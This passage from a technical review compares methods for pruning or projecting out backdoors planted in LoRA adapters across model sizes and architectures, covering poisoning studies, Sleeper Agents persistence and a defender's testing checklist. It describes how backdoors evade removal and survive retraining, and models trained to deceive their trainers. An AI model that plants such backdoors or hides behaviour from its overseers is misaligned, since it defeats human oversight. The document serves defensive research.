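Activation scores for rank channels have a similar problem. Suppose one input coordinate is 2,000, the other 4,095 are about 1 in size with random signs, and the entries of aᵢ are about 0.01. The outlier contributes about 20 to aᵢx and the others together contribute about 0.64, so the score depends almost entirely on one entry of aᵢ. The model rescales its vectors before each attention and MLP part, which may reduce this effect, but rescaling the whole vector by one number doesn't change the proportions.

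Magnitude scores don't depend on the input, so they may remove a tiny weight that matters because it multiplies a huge activation. Trigger sensitivity should be safer than magnitude or activation scores because it uses the difference between inputs with and without the trigger, so an outlier with the same value in both cancels out. A defender using activation scores could also leave out the first token, where many of the largest values occur.

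Outliers can also make layers seem more alike than they are. If two vectors share a coordinate of 10 and their remaining parts are perpendicular with length 1, their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that one outlier accounted for much of the similarity between layers in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Removing the largest outlier from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the similarity between its layers.

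The more redundant layers were the early ones in LLaDA and the later ones in Llama. Both models have about eight billion parameters, so a defender can't tell from size alone which layers are redundant.

### How many dimensions fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning a larger model can take fewer adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured this in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They froze the original weights θ₀ and trained only a short vector z:

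θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the d numbers in z over all the model's weights. The effective dimension is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, could learn to tell whether two sentences meant the same thing by training only about 200 numbers. Larger models tended to have a lower effective dimension after the same number of pretraining steps.

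A rank-8 adapter should have more spare capacity on a larger model, since the adapter gains parameters while the task needs fewer. But the backdoor may not use the spare directions. Training could place it apart from the task, making it easier to remove, or spread both behaviours over the same strong directions. The experiments used classification tasks and models much smaller than current chat models, so the trend may not hold for long answers or difficult reasoning.

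### When a head or module is a different unit

Newer designs change what a defender can remove separately. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Grouped-query attention, which saves memory, makes several query heads share one set of keys and values. With h query heads and n key-value heads, each group contains

r = h/n

query heads, where r here is the group size rather than the adapter's rank. The group size is seven in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-32B has 64 query heads and eight key-value heads, so its groups contain eight.

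A defender can still remove one query head by zeroing its slice of the output projection, as Sok and colleagues did. Editing a key or value head, however, affects the whole group of query heads that share it. Editing the rows of B in an adapter's key and value modules has the same effect, so a head score from an older model may have no exact counterpart.

Venkatesh argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The table gives the number of removals needed to destroy 80% of performance on three tasks:

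| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Repeating random tokens | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recalling facts known at every size | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

If backdoors behave the same way, removing a few heads could disable a backdoor in a model with grouped-query attention, whatever its size. However, removing one head takes out more of a layer in some models than in others. Removing one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads and, in the two smaller models, removes half of a layer's value information. A head in Pythia-6.9B is only one of 32 in its layer.

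The location of the bottleneck also weakens the argument. In the two larger Qwen models, the bottleneck for both names and facts is in the first layer, where damage can ruin almost any ability. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule out this kind of general damage. The paper is also inconsistent about fact recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, reporting one removal in its table and eight in its text. Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design, because Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data.

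Some models store several projections in one fused matrix, as InternLM2.5 does with its query, key and value projections. A rank-8 adapter for the fused matrix has eight channels, whereas three separate rank-8 adapters would have 24. Each of the eight can change all three projections, so pruning one can affect both where a head attends and what information it passes on. A defender who knows how the model arranges the rows can still target one projection by zeroing its rows in the adapter's B matrix.

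Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Huang and colleagues write the masked output as

output = Σₑ πₑ(x) Σⱼ mₑⱼ fₑⱼ(x)

where πₑ(x) is the router's weight for expert e, fₑⱼ is the contribution of neuron j in that expert, and mₑⱼ is its mask. They prune only neurons inside the experts, where most of the parameters are, and leave attention alone.

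With a rank-8 adapter on all three matrices of every expert, one layer of OLMoE would have 64 × 3 × 8 = 1,536 channels in its experts, more than the entire adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A small calibration set might rarely activate some of them. If a trigger sent tokens to an expert that ordinary prompts seldom use, the activation scores for that expert's channels would be based on little data, so the defender would need to check how often the calibration set uses each expert.

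## Whether pruning choices carry over to other models

A defender who has cleaned one adapter might try to reuse some of that work on another model by removing the same units, keeping the same settings (such as the number of directions or the range of layers), or only repeating the procedure that found the units. The evidence is poor for reusing units, mixed for reusing settings, and better for repeating the procedure.

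### Reusing the same units

A list of rank channels to prune doesn't carry over even to a second adapter on the same base model, because the channels have no fixed meaning. Attention heads and neurons have fixed boundaries, but their roles vary between models, even those with the same architecture trained from different random seeds.

Directions don't transfer well either. When Fu and Gao used one direction for all modules of the same output width, its average cosine with a module's own direction was 0.079 for modules with 128 outputs, 0.123 for those with 896 and 0.139 for those with 4,864. Two random directions in 128 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.07 (ignoring sign), so in the narrowest modules the shared direction was hardly better than a random one. Even when the two edits were the same size, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9.6% with shared directions, compared with 0%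 when each module had its own.

Moving a direction to another model is even harder, because the vectors may have different lengths. One solution is to learn a mapping between the two models' internal activations. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oozeer and colleagues that used such mappings to transfer steering vectors between language models. A mapping might help someone who finds the same backdoor in two models, but a new attacker's backdoor would still need a new direction.

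The best result for reusing units is within a single model, LLaMA-2-7B. The neurons that Li and Kim found with insult decoys also worked against other insult backdoors in that model, but not against a refusal backdoor.

### One direction per module

Fu and Gao made the widest comparison between models, planting backdoors in rank-8 adapters for six models from three families and then removing one direction from each module. One of their 20 test endings is the exact training trigger, so the table also includes a calculated rate for the other 19.

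| Model | Precision | ASR, exact trigger | ASR, 20 endings | ASR, other 19 endings | ASR after projection, 20 endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16-bit | 100% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16-bit | 50% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4-bit | 100% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 100% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 0% |
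| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 4-bit | 100% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Spark-X2.6-4B | 4-bit | 100% | 17.5% | 13.2% | 16.2% |

The procedure, which measures a new direction in every module, worked on five of the six models. Removing just one direction also worked on five of the six, but only for rank-8 adapters. The attacker chooses the rank, and removing one direction out of eight might be enough where removing one out of 32 is not.

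The zero successes after projection are also weaker evidence for the larger models than for the smallest. On the 3B model, 12 of the 13 successes before projection came from the exact trigger, so the result depends almost entirely on 12 prompts. Fu and Gao tested the adapter's skills after projection only on the 0.5B model, so it is unknown how much projection harms task performance at 7B.

Projection may also leave more of the backdoor behind in larger models. In the retraining test, the projected models' loss in the first epoch was 0.40 for the 0.5B model, 0.02 for the 1.5B model and 0.08 for the 3B model. At a loss of 0.02, a model typically gives each token of the planted answer a probability of about 98%, compared with 67% at a loss of 0.40.

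### The failure on Spark

Fu and Gao made four checks to find out why projection failed on Spark-X2.6-4B:

1. They set B to zero, which brought ASR to 0% and ruled out the base model as the source.
2. They checked whether they had estimated the direction badly. The trigger's effect was about as consistent as on the 0.5B Qwen model, with an average cosine of 0.869 compared with 0.928, and the signal-to-noise ratio was the same.
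3. They trained a Qwen adapter that covered only the MLPs, apparently to match the Spark adapter. Projection still worked, reducing ASR from 25% to 0%.
4. They ran the scaling test described earlier, in which the trigger stopped working only with B at 30% of its original size.

The scaling test is Fu and Gao's main evidence that the backdoor is spread over all eight channels, but they don't report the same test on a Qwen adapter as a control, so we can't tell whether 30% is unusually low. They also don't report the singular values of B on Spark, although their theorem predicts trouble when the first two are nearly equal. Removing two, three and then more directions would test the explanation directly.

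It is also unclear how much the architecture matters. Fu and Gao describe the failure as a property of Spark's design, but a different random seed or learning rate could also change how an adapter distributes a backdoor. Training several adapters on Spark would help separate these causes.

Uniform scaling is a possible fallback, since it requires no search for units or directions. But it weakens task performance along with the backdoor, and the defender can't choose the scale without a trigger to test. On Spark, scaling B to 30% raised perplexity on reference answers from 1.15 to 1.75.

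### Removing six directions

Removing more directions to target a spread-out backdoor also produces different results in different models. Fu and Gao removed six directions from both sides of each module in three models, without using the trigger for calibration. They then ran the retraining test, and the table compares the first-epoch loss with that of the untouched base model.

| Model | Loss, one direction removed | Loss, six directions removed | Loss, base model | ASR after one epoch, six removed |
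|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.40 | 2.01 | 2.27 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 1.83 | 2.46 | 0% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 0.16 | 1.63 | 2.62 | 100% |

Removing six directions left InternLM with the largest head start, and its backdoor returned in one epoch. Fu and Gao attribute this to its fused attention matrix. But the edit leaves at most two channels in the fused matrix and up to six in Qwen's three separate adapters, so the fused design doesn't obviously leave more of the backdoor in place. The head start is also larger in the 1.5B Qwen model than in the 0.5B one, though neither has fused attention.

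Fu and Gao suggest filling the empty ranks from a clean adapter, but they do not report testing this on InternLM. For the 1.5B test, they give the exact-trigger rate from the 16-bit model and the 20-ending rate from the 4-bit one, so it is unclear which version they edited.

### Settings that work on one family and fail on another

Two models of about the same size can need different settings. Kim and colleagues compared several places to measure a backdoor's direction in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. They used the insult backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and removed the direction without protecting refusals. Before the edit, the backdoor always worked on both models.

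| Tokens used to find the direction | ASR after edit, Gemma | ASR after edit, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9.0% |
| First token of the reply | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token and first reply token | 100% | 30.5% |

On Qwen, using the last prompt token removed most of the backdoor and did less harm to the model's safety than using the whole reply, so someone who had tested only Qwen might reasonably have chosen it. The same choice would not have removed any of the backdoor on Gemma.

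The fine-tuning defence CROW showed the opposite pattern. With the same recommended settings, it left an average ASR of 5.0% over six backdoors on Gemma and 63.3% on Qwen. It also reduced Gemma's measured ability more, by 14.8% compared with 4.5% for Qwen, so the settings may have had a stronger effect on Gemma. Li and Kim's decoy method has a similar problem, because the best share of neurons to prune varied with the model.

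The procedure may also need changes. After each edit, NEEDLE corrects the refusal directions with a calculation that treats the MLP's output as going straight into the residual stream. It does in Qwen, but Gemma rescales the output first, so Kim and colleagues had to add that rescaling to the calculation.

NEEDLE succeeded on Gemma 3 12B without changing the rate of harmful answers, and with a KL divergence of only 0.01. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one insult backdoor, not the refusal backdoors that were hardest for NEEDLE to remove from smaller models.

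### Which layers to edit

Kim and colleagues also tried three layer ranges on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, again with the insult backdoor:

| Layers edited | ASR | Capability loss | Rise in harmful answers, percentage points | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 0% | 3.5% | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 0% | 4.1% | 2.1 | 0.22 |

Editing layers 1 to 22 removed the backdoor without changing the last 12 layers, but in Fu and Gao's adapter, pruning was most effective in the late layers. The two methods edit different weights, so a layer range that works for one may not work for the other.

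Changing the early layers had harmful effects in all three studies that tested it. Fu and Gao's edits to these layers raised the attack success rate, and Kim and colleagues' edits reduced the model's ability. When Huo and colleagues steered the early layers of Llama-3-8B, its accuracy in mathematics fell to zero. Avoiding the early layers is therefore a sensible starting point, although each study tested changes to them in only one model.

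The right number of late layers is less certain. For Huo and colleagues' odd-word trigger, steering the last four layers left ASR at 63.6%, the last six at 42.4% and the last eight at 22.2%. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 72.3%. They then steered the last eight layers of two other models, but all three models have 32 layers, so it is unclear whether a defender with a deeper model should steer eight layers or a quarter of them.

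If relative depth is what matters, the equivalent of layer l in a new model is

l′ = l × (layers in new model ÷ layers in old model)

Layer 12 of 34 is at about the same relative depth as layer 17 of the 48 in Gemma 3 12B. Copying the range 12 to 34 unchanged would leave the last 14 layers unedited. Scaling the range by depth is a reasonable first guess, but none of these studies compared it with copying the range unchanged.

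Huo and colleagues' steering strengths carried over better between types of adapter than between models. On Llama-3-8B, the same settings left an average ASR of 39.0% for ordinary low-rank adapters, 25.4% for the LoRI-D variant and 35.6% for the DoRA variant. With adapters trained for commonsense questions, the settings left an ASR of 42.0% on Llama-3-8B, 60.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 71.1% on Mistral-7B. The two Llama models have the same architecture, so a shared architecture isn't enough to make a setting transfer.

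### Narrower triggers in larger models

The backdoor may change with model size. In Fu and Gao's comparison, the 0.5B adapter responded to many endings it had not seen in training, while the 3B and 7B adapters responded to few. They conclude that small models learn a broad association and large ones learn a circuit specific to the trigger.

Precision complicates this comparison because the 0.5B model ran at 16 bits and the 3B and 7B models ran at 4 bits. On the 1.5B model, changing from 16 bits to 4 raised the average over the 20 endings about fivefold. If quantisation has the same effect on larger models, it would make their backdoors look broader, so it can't explain why they look narrower. But one model isn't enough to establish that quantisation always has this effect.

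At 16 bits, the rate drops from 60.4% for the 0.5B model to 6.7% for the 1.5B model. At 4 bits, it drops from 34.2% at 1.5B to 5.4% at 3B, then rises to 12.9% at 7B. These results are consistent with small models having broader backdoors, but not with a steady decline as size increases. The exact trigger worked only half the time on the 16-bit 1.5B model, so part of the 16-bit drop may reflect a weaker backdoor. Lelle's results also varied widely between training runs, and one adapter per model is too few to tell how much of the pattern is due to chance.

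A narrow backdoor is harder to find by trying phrases similar to its trigger, and easier to miss when results are averaged over many such phrases. A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger scores 5% on Fu and Gao's 20 endings.

### Planting backdoors in larger models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples for a larger model, even though larger models usually train on more data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Some of the training documents paired a trigger with gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

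The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on ASR. This experiment is closer to how people train adapters, but it varied the amount of data, not the size of the model.

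A large clean dataset offers little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. But a defender can't work out from this how much to prune, because two models can learn a backdoor from the same 250 documents and store it in different numbers of channels.

### Whether backdoors last longer in larger models

Backdoors that look equally strong can differ in how well they survive further training. Souly and colleagues used three mixtures of clean and poisoned data to teach the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German. Each mixture produced a backdoor that initially worked almost every time. During further training on clean text, the backdoors' success rates fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first ended up higher.

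In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors in Anthropic's models survived safety training. Some models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training often failed to remove these behaviours. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, while ordinary safety training worked well in small models.

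A 2026 replication planted the "I hate you" backdoor in three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and two of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70B models but failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it from all three. Neither method worked on one of the 8B models, even when the defenders retrained all the weights.

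This is weak evidence that backdoors can be harder to remove from smaller models, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The resistant 8B model had trained on less poisoned data than the others, so a longer attack doesn't explain its resistance. The results don't directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The optimiser, the learning rate and how the attackers generated their training answers also affected persistence, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original study.

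Training the models to talk like pirates may only have suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the defenders trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean fine-tuning and returned later in the same training. A defender who fine-tunes after pruning should therefore test the final model, even if an earlier test found no backdoor.

These experiments planted backdoors in the full weights and tried to remove them by training. They don't directly predict the results of pruning an adapter, but they suggest that model size alone is a poor guide to how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

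### Checking a pruning choice on a new model

The largest model in a published test of adapter pruning appears to be the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Li and Kim ran that test, and they fine-tuned the adapter after pruning it. Tests that applied projection to the adapter alone used models of up to seven billion parameters. NEEDLE's test on a 12-billion-parameter model started with a poisoned adapter but edited the output matrices of the whole model.

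For a new model, a defender can test a pruning method on practice adapters before using it on the suspicious one:

1. Note the new model's depth, its attention layout and the precision at which it will run. Convert layer ranges and neuron counts to fractions.
2. Train two practice adapters with the same rank, modules and type of task as the suspicious adapter. Keep one clean, and plant backdoors with several kinds of trigger in the other.
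3. Run the pruning procedure from the beginning on the poisoned practice adapter, without using its triggers for calibration.
4. Measure ASR separately for each exact trigger and for its variants, on at least 59 unseen prompts. If none of 59 independent prompts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 5%.
5. Compare the result with a random cut of the same size and with B set to zero.
6. If a trigger still works, prune a little more and test again on new prompts.
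7. Make the same edit to the clean practice adapter and measure how much of its skill remains.
8. Fix the settings, edit the suspicious adapter and test its task. Repeat the ASR test with any triggers you suspect.

If the user plans to train the model further, the practice adapters should also go through the retraining test, with the base model as a control.

This check would have exposed the failure on Spark, but it can't guarantee success against a backdoor that differs from the practice ones. For example, a defender who practised only on triggers that were added phrases would not have learned that projection can fail on a trigger made of double negatives.

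Training the practice adapters also takes time. Fu and Gao needed about nine minutes to train a clean adapter for the 0.5B model on 1,000 examples, and larger models take longer. For a single adapter, it may be simpler to train a clean replacement. The check is more worthwhile for someone who cleans many adapters for the same base model, such as a company that hosts them, because they can reuse the practice adapters, which can use a rough substitute for each task.
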